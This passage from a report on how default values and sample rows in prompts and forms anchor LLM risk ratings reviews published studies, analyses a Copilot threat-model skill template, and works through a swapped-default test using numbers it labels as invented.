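Majority bias persisted as models improved. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on photographs of skin lesions, with labelled examples in the prompt. The share of new lesions that the models called cancerous rose almost linearly with the share of cancerous examples. When cancer was more common among the examples with one skin tone, the models also predicted it more often for new patients with that skin tone, by up to 30 percentage points. A template whose sample rows rate every outside supplier "high" could similarly lead a model to rate outside suppliers as riskier than in-house systems.

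On the second view, this can be good reasoning, because the share of cancerous examples is a base rate if the examples are a fair sample. Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the examples to the rates they expect in practice. But the example rows in a risk template are seldom a fair sample, because template writers tend to choose clear and dramatic cases. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, found, somewhat reassuringly, that majority bias was smaller in the larger models and in those with instruction training, at least when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

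A sample row on a risk form usually has a score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether such a score affects the ones a model gives. They had noticed the problem while using a model to grade a financial assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiments, five models graded answers from 1 to 5, with or without a scored reference answer. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answer they were grading a score close to the reference's.

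A reference with the full 5 points changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the model and the test, but the new scores generally agreed better with human graders. An example can therefore change many ratings without doing harm. For comparison, listing the same score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's on one set of answers.

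These results apply only partly to sample rows, because each reference answered the same question as the answer under review, while a sample row usually describes a different system. The solved cases in SAFARI's prompts were more like references, because engineers had rated them on the same scale and for the same kind of fault. Li and colleagues' lower-scored references were also worse answers, so the text changed along with the number, whereas a swapped-default test would change only the number.

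### Copying into structured output

Some tools enforce a schema through constrained generation, which lets the model choose only words and numbers that fit. A hospital study suggests that this can worsen copying from examples. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography*, Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,342 heart examination reports in Portuguese. Each model had to fill in a JSON template with up to ten blood flow measurements, most of which were absent from any given report.

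Some prompts had no examples, some had three sample reports with realistic measurements, and some had three with impossible measurements. The researchers also tried a filter that deleted any extracted value that did not appear in the report. The table shows the share of values extracted by GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, that were correct.

| Examples in the prompt | Free output | Constrained output | Constrained output with filter |
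|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| Realistic values | 93.9% | 73.4% | 91.2% |
| Impossible values | 94.1% | 87.6% | 91.8% |

The examples made almost no difference with free output, but with constrained output, realistic examples lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 73.4%. The filter raised it to 91.2%, so many of the wrong values were not in the report and most likely came from the examples. However, Morgado and colleagues did not count copies directly. In the runs with impossible values, they also deleted every answer outside the possible range, which would have removed most copied values along with some other errors. The better result in the last row may be due more to that deletion than to any change in the model's behaviour.

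The models in this study were fairly small, and finding a measurement in a report is easier to check than judging a risk. Still, a tool like AegisShield combines realistic example values with a required output format, the two conditions under which the models did badly. The study did not test the kind of structured output that AegisShield uses, however.

Topics as well as numbers may carry over from examples. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on a system that extracts legal issues from court decisions, mentions the risk that sample judgments will bias the results towards their own topics. Similarly, a sample entry about stolen logins could lead to a threat model with too many login threats.

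### What a text search can and cannot find

Software can easily catch a model that returns the template itself. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) sorted the failures of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in 3,997 attempts to fill in a schema. In one type of failure, schema mirroring, the model returns the schema's definitions instead of an entry. A simple check for words that belong only in definitions can detect this. A score copied from a sample row would pass this check, and Verma did not examine whether the values were correct.

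A search works well for long or unusual text, such as a sample threat's description or a complete set of scores. If a model chose each of the five DREAD scores independently, with every value from 4 to 9 equally likely, the chance of matching all five scores in a particular sample would be 1 in 7,776 (6⁵). Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so matches will be more common, but an exact match in several rows would still be good evidence of copying.

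On a short scale, a single score that matches a sample entry is very weak evidence of copying. Suppose the sample rows on a five-point scale have ratings of 2, 3 and 5, and the right rating is 4. Three of the four possible wrong ratings then match a sample, so a model that picked a wrong rating at random would seem to be copying in 75% of its errors. The definition of copy bias suits questions with many possible answers much better than a five-point risk scale.

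Searching an assessment for values copied from the template misses cases where the template shifts the rating to a different number. On the creative writing text, GPT-4.1 gave scores beginning with a 4 after an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The earlier score lowered the rating but did not reappear, so a reader with only the finished assessment would have had no sign of its effect. The researchers could see the shift only because they had also run the test without an earlier score.

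Software can instead compare the output with the evidence. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) did this for medical risk scores, using notes on 1,200 invented emergency patients. A model had to support each finding with an exact quotation from the patient's notes, and the software treated the finding as unknown if the quotation was not there. The study also showed that a default in the software can cause errors without any copying by a model. When the software counted missing findings as normal, 8.5% of patients ended up in a risk category that was too low, compared with 0.1% when it kept them as unknown and asked a simulated doctor about those that could change the result. The filter in the heart study had a similar aim, but it also deleted some correct values, for example when the model had correctly read the typing error ",93" as 0.93. Quotation checks suit facts that somebody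 has written down, such as a blood pressure or a login method. A system description rarely states the likelihood of an attack, so a model usually has nothing to quote for that rating.

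## Can a form be designed so that its defaults are not copied?

A form's designer can leave out values that a model might copy, make copies easier to spot, or hide old scores until the model has given its own. These changes to the form look more promising than changes to its wording, but most of the evidence for them comes from people, and each has drawbacks. In the experiments on models, telling the model it could edit a value, warning it to ignore the value, or asking it for several estimates gave mixed results. A recent template for GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, makes several of the changes to the form but still contains the kinds of numbers they are meant to keep out.

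### A template for GitHub Copilot

The template comes from Chegu's *Add threat-model-analyst skill* (2026), a contribution to awesome-copilot, a shared collection of Copilot add-ons. A skill is a folder of instructions that Copilot loads for a particular task. With this one, Copilot reads a software project's code and writes a threat model, using the six STRIDE categories and a seventh, abuse, for misuse of legitimate features.

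Some of the skill's features should limit copying. Chegu provides eight skeletons for the output files, and the model must copy them word for word and replace each [FILL] marker. Many fields accept only listed values, such as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low for severity. Other ratings follow from facts about the system. A threat is Tier 1 if an outsider can exploit it with no prior access, Tier 2 if it requires an ordinary login, and Tier 3 if it requires control of the host machine. A model that applies this rule has little room to copy a tier from an example.

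However, the model also reads a file on output formats, which contains a complete sample finding about a web service with no login check. The sample has a severity of Critical, a CVSS score of 9.3, a Tier 1 rating and the code CWE-306, the catalogue number for missing authentication. A second sample, about a database with no login check, has the same severity, tier, code and CVSS vector (the string that determines the score), but a score of 9.4. A vector has only one correct score, so at least one of the samples is wrong. If a finished report paired that vector with the wrong score, one of these samples would be the most likely source.

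Chegu also describes a typical analysis, in which an outside platform, such as a cloud provider's login service, handles 5% to 15% of the threats, the team's own code handles 20% to 40%, and the rest remain open. For the 97 threats in one of the samples, that would mean 5 to 15 for the platform, 19 to 39 for the team and 44 to 73 open. The model must re-examine the platform's threats if their share exceeds 20%, but not if it is low, so the check can only lower that share.

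The skill's *Analysis Principles* adds minimums of 8 findings for a small project, 12 for a medium one and 18 for a large one. It also allows a platform share of up to 35% for Kubernetes operators, which are programs that manage other software on a cluster of machines. A separate limit makes sense on the second view, because operators leave more of their security to the platform. These figures may all be informative defaults drawn from experience, but Chegu gives no source for them.

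In Yang's proofreading experiment, GPT and Claude models usually reported exactly as many errors as the prompt told them to expect. Chegu's figures are ranges and minimums, so their effect may be weaker. A model that finds fewer weaknesses than the minimum must look again at areas such as passwords and logging, but it must not report a weakness without confirming that it exists. These two rules would conflict in a small project with only three real weaknesses.

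The skill requires the model to check its own work, but many of the checks concern layout, such as whether the first finding's heading starts with "FIND-01". According to the *Verification Checklist*, the agent that wrote a file should check it immediately, while the content is still in its context. Another rule requires the model to delete any of Chegu's instructions that have ended up in the report. This rule probably exists because earlier runs had copied them.

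A few checks could catch a copied rating. A Tier 1 finding cannot have a CVSS vector that requires local access, and an updated report on a program that runs only on one desktop machine should not normally use a vector for network attacks. The second check would catch the sample vector if the model copied it into such a report, but not if the model copied it into a report on a public web service.

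Contributors revised the collection in August 2026 but left the typical shares and the sample finding in awesome-copilot's *Output Formats* unchanged. They fixed 11 badly nested or unclosed blocks across the collection. Such errors can make sample text run into the surrounding instructions, leaving a model with even fewer cues about which parts are examples.

### Blank fields and placeholders

An empty field has no default to copy, so whoever completes it must choose a value. Some of the best evidence on people comes from hospitals whose software used to fill in the number of opioid tablets on a prescription. In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018) studied a US emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets without telling the doctors. The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23%, a net pull of about 0.27. Twenty was still the most common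 choice, so nearly half of the earlier prescriptions for 20 may have been for that number even without the default.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change at a hospital in Memphis in 2018. The average prescription fell from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets. Senior surgeons and all groups of emergency staff cut their prescriptions by about five or six tablets, but surgical trainees barely changed theirs. Lord and colleagues suggest that the old default of 20 tablets may have shaped the trainees' habits, though that number may also have suited their patients. They also cite two studies in which removing a default had little effect, possibly because those defaults were only 15 tablets.

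Both are before-and-after studies from a period when American doctors were under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids. A randomised trial, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (2021), covered 21,331 prescriptions at 36 sites. Lowering the default to 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. The trial is firmer evidence that defaults affect prescriptions, but it doesn't show what effect a blank field would have.

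It is also unclear whether the blank field led to better prescriptions. In the Wisconsin researchers' hospital study, quantities varied more after the change. Santistevan and colleagues think this may mean that doctors matched quantities more closely to each patient's pain, but each doctor might instead have prescribed their own usual quantity. A model given a blank field could likewise rely on a score from a sample elsewhere in the prompt, or on a rating that was common in its training data.

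A blank field works better if the model is allowed to leave it blank. When Feng and colleagues allowed "undetermined" as a rating, two recent Claude models used it. Chegu allows only "Open", "Mitigated" and "Platform" as a threat's status. The output file bans "Needs Review", although *Analysis Principles* permits it for some threats. The report does have a separate table for questions that still need checking.

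When a component's exposure is unknown, the default in *Analysis Principles* is that an attacker would need to run code on the same machine, which makes the threat Tier 2. Chegu calls this default safe, and it does prevent a model from declaring an emergency without evidence. But if the component is open to the internet, the default rates a Tier 1 threat as Tier 2.

A placeholder such as [FILL] shows where the answer goes without suggesting one, and software can easily find any left unfilled. However, it gives the model no example of a valid answer, which matters most for weak models such as Mistral-7B. A description such as "whole number from 1 to 10" would give the format without a sample score. If the output is JSON with a numeric field, the schema must also allow an empty value, or the software will force the model to replace the placeholder with a number.

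Designers can also use impossible sample values, so that software can reject any copies, as it did in the study of heart reports. The chosen method has to cover the whole prompt, because a [FILL] marker in the severity field does less good if the model has just read a sample rated Critical, with a score of 9.3.

### Evidence before the rating

A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the evidence it writes can influence a rating only if it comes before the rating. Otherwise, it can only support a choice the model has already made. Chegu requires evidence for every finding, including the code or settings that determine what access an attacker needs. OpenAI's *Security Threat Model*, a skill for the same task, likewise tells the model to base each claim about the system's design on the project's files and to state its assumptions.

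In Chegu's format, though, each finding starts with the severity and CVSS score, and the evidence comes later. The model has already examined the code and listed the threats by then, so it should have some basis for the score. Still, moving the two ratings below the evidence would do no harm and would make the evidence more likely to affect them.

Requiring evidence may not be enough to remove an anchor, since the doctors in Iowa were not helped by having to justify their estimates. It is most useful when a program or a person can check the evidence independently. Chegu's sample cites line 45 of a file, so a reviewer can open the file and see whether the login check is missing. If it is, that confirms the weakness but not the score of 9.3.

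The requirement can also exclude real risks that leave no trace in the code, such as employees sharing a password. A designer could keep a separate list for these, so that the model doesn't have to omit them or invent evidence.

A checklist can make a model look for weaknesses it might otherwise miss, but its wording can also suggest what to find. *Analysis Principles* has a checklist of technologies with a column for the "common finding" in each. The entry for Redis, a type of database, says that authentication is off by default and points to a finding. Chegu tells the model to add a finding only if it identifies an actual threat, but the entry still works like a sample answer. The question "Does this Redis database require a password?" would prompt the same check without suggesting the result.

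### Rating before the earlier score appears

Hiding last year's score until the model has rated the risk keeps the score from influencing the rating. The team can still use the old score afterwards. Chegu's instructions for updating a threat model, *Incremental Orchestrator*, use the opposite order. The language model first loads the old findings, severities and tiers as an "inherited inventory", and then looks at what has changed in the code.

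The update has some protection against old mistakes. The model must work out again, from the current code, what access an attacker would need, and it can report weaknesses that the first analysis missed. But it can mark an old finding only as still present, fixed, partially mitigated or removed with its component, so there is no status for a finding that the first analysis rated wrongly. If a model copied a 9.3 from the sample in March, the score could remain through every update as long as the code stayed the same.

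The skill stores old results in named fields, so a program could remove the severities, scores and tiers before the model sees them. The model would still get each threat's identifier, component and description. The description might include words that suggest the old rating, such as "critical", so the program would need to remove those too. Once the model had rated the threats, the program could compare the new ratings with the old ones and send large differences to a person.

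The main drawback is extra work. Suppose a register has 200 rows and the model's ratings differ by two or more points between identical runs in 10% of cases. If a difference of two points triggers a review, people will have to check about 20 rows even when nothing has changed. A person or a fixed formula should compare the old and new scores. If the model is shown the old score and asked to reconcile the two, it may simply adopt the old one, as Claude readily dropped its own price for a suggested one in the pricing experiment.

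Apache Magpie (2026), a set of AI skills for open-source maintainers, tested its own threat model blind. The project ran about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts through a draft of the model, apparently without using the original outcomes. After three of its claims were narrowed, the draft no longer dismissed any problem that the project had fixed. The test concerned categories rather than scores, but it shows how a new assessment can be checked against old decisions without being based on them.

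People can also rate the risks themselves before consulting the model. *AI assisted*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, recommends that teams write their own threat models and use AI to challenge them. Equinor's reason is that the team learns from thinking through its system together. This order also keeps any default scores the model copies out of the first draft, although the model could then anchor on the team's scores unless the team removes them before the review.

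### Labels that say where a value comes from

If a default stays on the form, a label can show whether it deserves any weight. Apache Magpie labels the claims in its threat model according to their source:

- "Documented" means that one of the project's own files states the claim.
- "Maintainer" means that a member of the project's management committee confirmed it, and the label includes the date.
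- "Assumption" means a cautious default that nobody has approved.
- "Inferred" means that somebody worked it out from the code, or from a missing feature.

Under the project's current rules, nobody may use an assumption or an inference to dismiss a security report. The reviewed version lists 36 claimed security properties, of which 27 are documented and 9 are confirmed by maintainers. A risk form could likewise show where a likelihood of 3 came from, with a label such as "placeholder", "median of 50 incident records, 2025" or "expert rating, March 2026".

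In Jhang's experiment, labels made a large difference to some models but little to gpt-oss-120b. A rule like Apache Magpie's helps even when labels don't affect a model, because software can enforce the rule. For example, the software could keep a row open until its placeholder rating is replaced.

To label each value with its source, someone has to find out where it came from, which may be impossible for an old register. A wrong label can also be worse than none, because a guess labelled "expert rating" could have more influence than an unexplained 3.

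### Examples in a different format

An example is most likely to affect a model's answer when the same field name and punctuation come before both. Changing the example's format should weaken this match. *Using Semantic Examples to Mitigate Syntactic Conflicts in Constrained LLM Output* (Phoenix, 2025) proposes giving examples in one data format when the model must answer in another. For instance, a designer might write the sample finding as a paragraph and ask for the answer in JSON.

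Phoenix's proposal is meant to stop examples from clashing with a required schema, and it reports no test of whether models copy fewer values. A model can still read "the likelihood is 8" in a paragraph and put an 8 in the field. Removing the scores from the example would prevent copying more reliably, but the model would learn less about how to use the scale.

A compromise is to keep the sample scores but put them on a different scale from the answer. Anchors on a different scale had smaller effects on people, so a sample with letter grades might influence a ten-point rating less than a sample with an 8. The team could also draw the sample scores at random for each run. The scores would still influence individual ratings, but they would not favour the same number over many runs, and the team could measure their effect using ratings from its ordinary work. But the text of the sample would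 no longer match its score, which could confuse a model about what the scale means.

### What AI advice does to the people who read it

A person usually reads the model's ratings and may give them a lot of weight. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research consultancy. In August 2025, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to reveal common biases. One group had no AI, and another could choose to chat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two more groups had to message it at least once before answering. For one of these, BIT had told the model to ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

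In the anchoring test, people said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000, then gave their own estimate. The number was labeled as random in the question, but the label alone didn't prevent anchoring. Among people without AI, the median estimate was still about 24,000 higher after the high number, which gives an anchoring index of 24,000/49,900, or 0.48.

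Among people who had to consult the ordinary version of Gemini, the difference was only about 2,000, an index of 0.04. After the low number, the median estimate was roughly 600 without AI and 8,800 with it. Much of the improvement probably came from Gemini's ability to recall the correct answer, about 9,900, but a model has no correct risk rating to recall.

The reflective version asked questions such as how the problem would look from the opposite perspective. Selective accessibility theory predicts that such questions would reduce anchoring by bringing evidence against the number to mind. The high and low groups still differed by about 20,000, which was not significantly less than without AI. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, and the questions were general and did not directly ask why the number might be wrong. Still, the result gives little support for relying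 on reflection to remove the effect of an anchor in a form.

The ordinary version also reduced two other biases, but it made a third worse. In the test of that third bias, people chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle that included the print edition. Some also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the bundle. Adding the decoy lowered the share of people who chose the cheap option by about 10 percentage points without AI and 30 points with the ordinary version. In BIT's testing, Gemini could explain that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

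These results are uncertain because many more people dropped out of the groups with AI. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary version and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropout could greatly reduce or even reverse some of the effects. The trial also used everyday questions, not risk register reviews.

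It nevertheless suggests that a human reviewer may not correct a rating the model copied from the template. If the model keeps a template's 3, the reviewer sees the 3 as the model's advice and may move towards it. A team could guard against this by having reviewers rate a random sample of rows before they see the model's scores. BIT found no significant differences between the groups when they later answered questions on two of the biases without AI, so people who have used good advice may still be influenced by a bad number when they work without it.

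### A swapped-default test, worked through

A team can find out whether a model copies the defaults in its form by changing them and having the model rate the same threats again. In an example with invented numbers, a model rates the likelihood of 40 threats on a ten-point scale, once with a blank field, once with a default of 3 and once with a default of 8. Each run starts a new conversation, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Experts also rate the threats, without seeing the defaults or the model's answers. The team acts on any threat rated 7 or higher.

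| Number of threats | Experts' rating | Blank field | Default of 3 | Default of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Retention is the share of ratings that equal the default. With a default of 3, the model gives 18 of the 40 threats a 3, so retention is 45%. With a default of 8, it gives 22 of them an 8, so retention is 55%.

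Some of these ratings would have matched the default anyway. The model gives six 3s (15%) and eight 8s (20%) on the blank form. Subtracting these shares leaves a net pull of 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 for the default of 3 and 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 for the default of 8.

The average rating is 4.65 with the low default and 6.55 with the high one, so the anchoring index is (6.55 − 4.65)/(8 − 3) = 0.38. The next table compares all three forms with the experts.

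| | Blank field | Default of 3 | Default of 8 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.65 | 4.65 | 6.55 | 5.65 |
| Threats rated 7 or more | 8 | 5 | 22 | 12 |
| Ratings that match the experts' | 32 | 15 | 18 | – |
| Average distance from the experts' rating | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | – |

Judged against the experts' ratings, more than half of the retained defaults were correct. Of the 18 threats that kept the default of 3, ten were rated correctly and eight were not. The model had already rated six of those ten correctly on the blank form, and it rated the other four correctly only when the form included the default. Of the 22 retained 8s, 12 were correct and ten were wrong.

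Counting copies also misses some of the errors a default causes. The default of 3 caused errors in 21 ratings that had been correct on the blank form, but only eight of them became 3s. Ten fell from 6 to 5 and three from 8 to 6, and a reviewer who searched the finished assessment for 3s would not find those 13 errors.

The effect on decisions depends on where the ratings fall relative to the action threshold. The blank form misses four of the 12 threats that the experts would act on, and the default of 3 misses seven. The default of 8 catches all 12 but adds ten false alarms. A team that would accept those false alarms to avoid missing a threat could select the same 22 threats, with more accurate ratings, by using the blank form and lowering the action threshold to 6.

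A real test needs several runs of each form, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't change. Repeating the blank form shows how much of the difference is chance. Experts disagree too, so the team should decide beforehand how close a rating has to be to count as a match. If ratings within one point counted, the scores would be 32 for the blank form, 25 for the default of 3 and 26 for the default of 8. The defaults would still lower the score, but by less than when only exact matches count.

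For the Copilot template, one version of the test would keep the project's code unchanged and replace the typical platform share of 5% to 15% with 30% to 40%. The 20% limit would also have to be removed, since it would push the share back down. If the model then assigned many more threats to the platform, the stated range would be influencing the result, and an expert's classification of the same threats would show which version was more accurate. The sample finding's CVSS score is harder to change, because a lower score would contradict the finding's description. Removing the sample's ratings but keeping its text would make a cleaner comparison.
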